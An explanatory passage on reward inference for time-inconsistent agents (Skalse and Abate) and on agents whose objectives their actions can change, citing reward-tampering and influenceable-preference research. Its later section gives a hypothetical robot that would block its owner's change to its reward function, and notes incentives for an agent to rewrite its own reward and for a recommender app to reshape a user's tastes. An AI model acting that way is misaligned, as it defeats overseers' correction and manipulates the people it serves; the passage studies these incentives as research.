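In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate study what an observer could learn from unlimited observations of a naive, precommitted or sophisticated agent in an environment where every episode ends. In their model, the probability of each action rises exponentially with its value to the agent, so the observer can also learn how strongly the agent prefers one action to another.

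An observer's conclusion about a person's preferences depends on the type of agent the observer assumes. Suppose a person repeatedly declines a gym membership. If the person is naive, even the plan to buy it and exercise must look unattractive to them today. If the person is sophisticated, that plan may look attractive, but they expect not to carry it out.

Knowing a person's discount function and whether they are naive or sophisticated isn't enough to identify their reward function. In the gym example, there is another reward function that an observer could not distinguish from the original, whichever type the person is.

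| | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 14 |
| Going home as a member | 0 | −30 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Buy, then exercise, with hyperbolic weights | 1 | 1 |
| Buy, then go home, with hyperbolic weights | −1 | −1 |
| Buy, then exercise, with γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −3.1 |

The alternative lowers both of the member's options by 30, so the difference between them doesn't change. It also raises the reward for buying by 15, which exactly offsets the later loss of 30 when that loss is weighted by 1/2. But an adviser helping this person plan consistently with γ = 0.9 would recommend joining under the original rewards and not joining under the alternative.

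Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the value of every action by the same amount. Finding an equally exact condition for precommitted agents is still an open problem. They also prove that, for all three types, if the agent's discount weight on the next step isn't γ, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under geometric discounting with factor γ. This holds in any episodic environment where the agent's actions can affect which state comes next.

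That result doesn't require the observed agent to be inconsistent. The two reward functions in the table would also be indistinguishable if the person discounted geometrically with a factor of 0.5. But an observer of a geometric discounter can at least recover the best policy for that person's own discount factor. Skalse and Abate show that for any other kind of discounting, there are environments where the behaviour doesn't identify the optimal policy for any geometric discount factor.

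Observing the same person in several environments can help to tell which rewards they have. Suppose a new member has to wait an extra step before using the gym. A sophisticated person with the original rewards would still decline to join, since joining and then going home is worth −1. With the alternative rewards, joining would be worth 14 − 30/3 = 4, so the person would join.

### Objectives that actions can change

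In all these methods, the agent's objectives may change with time, but its actions don't affect those objectives. However, the system that Wolpert and Tumer's agents run on could overwrite their goals, so an agent's action now might determine which goal it has later.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose reward functions can change. It considers agents that judge future outcomes by their present reward function, and distinguishes those that take their later objectives into account from those that ignore them.

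Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every box it packs, and can pack ten a day. Tonight its owner will change the reward function to reward cleaning shelves instead. The robot could spend half of today blocking the change. Judged by its present reward function, blocking the change yields 5 today and 10 on each later day, while allowing it yields 10 today and nothing afterwards.

| | Blocks the change | Allows the change |
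|---|---|---|
| Robot that predicts its later behaviour | 5 + 10 = 15 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Robot that assumes it will keep packing | 5 + 10 = 15 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

The robot that predicts its behaviour correctly has a reason to block the change in its objective, just as a sophisticated person with a film coupon has a reason to give it to a friend. The robot that ignores the change has no such reason, so its owner can correct it more easily. But it plans badly, and might spend today preparing boxes that it will never pack.

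A robot that scored each day by the reward function in force that day would instead have an incentive to change its reward function to one that is easier to satisfy.

Similar questions arise when an AI system serves a person whose tastes it can influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight definitions of what such a system should optimise. Several differ in which of the person's successive preferences count.

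Suppose an app shows someone either science or gossip each day for four days. At first the person values science at 3 a day and gossip at 2. After two days of gossip, the person values gossip at 5 and science at 0.

| | Four days of science | Four days of gossip |
|---|---|---|
| By the person's initial tastes | 12 | 8 |
| By the tastes held on each day | 12 | 14 |
| By the person's final tastes | 12 | 20 |

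Judging the app by the person's tastes each day, or by their final tastes, rewards it for changing what the person likes. Judging it by their initial tastes removes this incentive, but the app would then keep serving those tastes even if the person had outgrown them for unrelated reasons. A stricter rule would allow the app to influence someone only if all their possible later selves would approve, but this could rule out almost all influence, including a good education. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight definitions either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.
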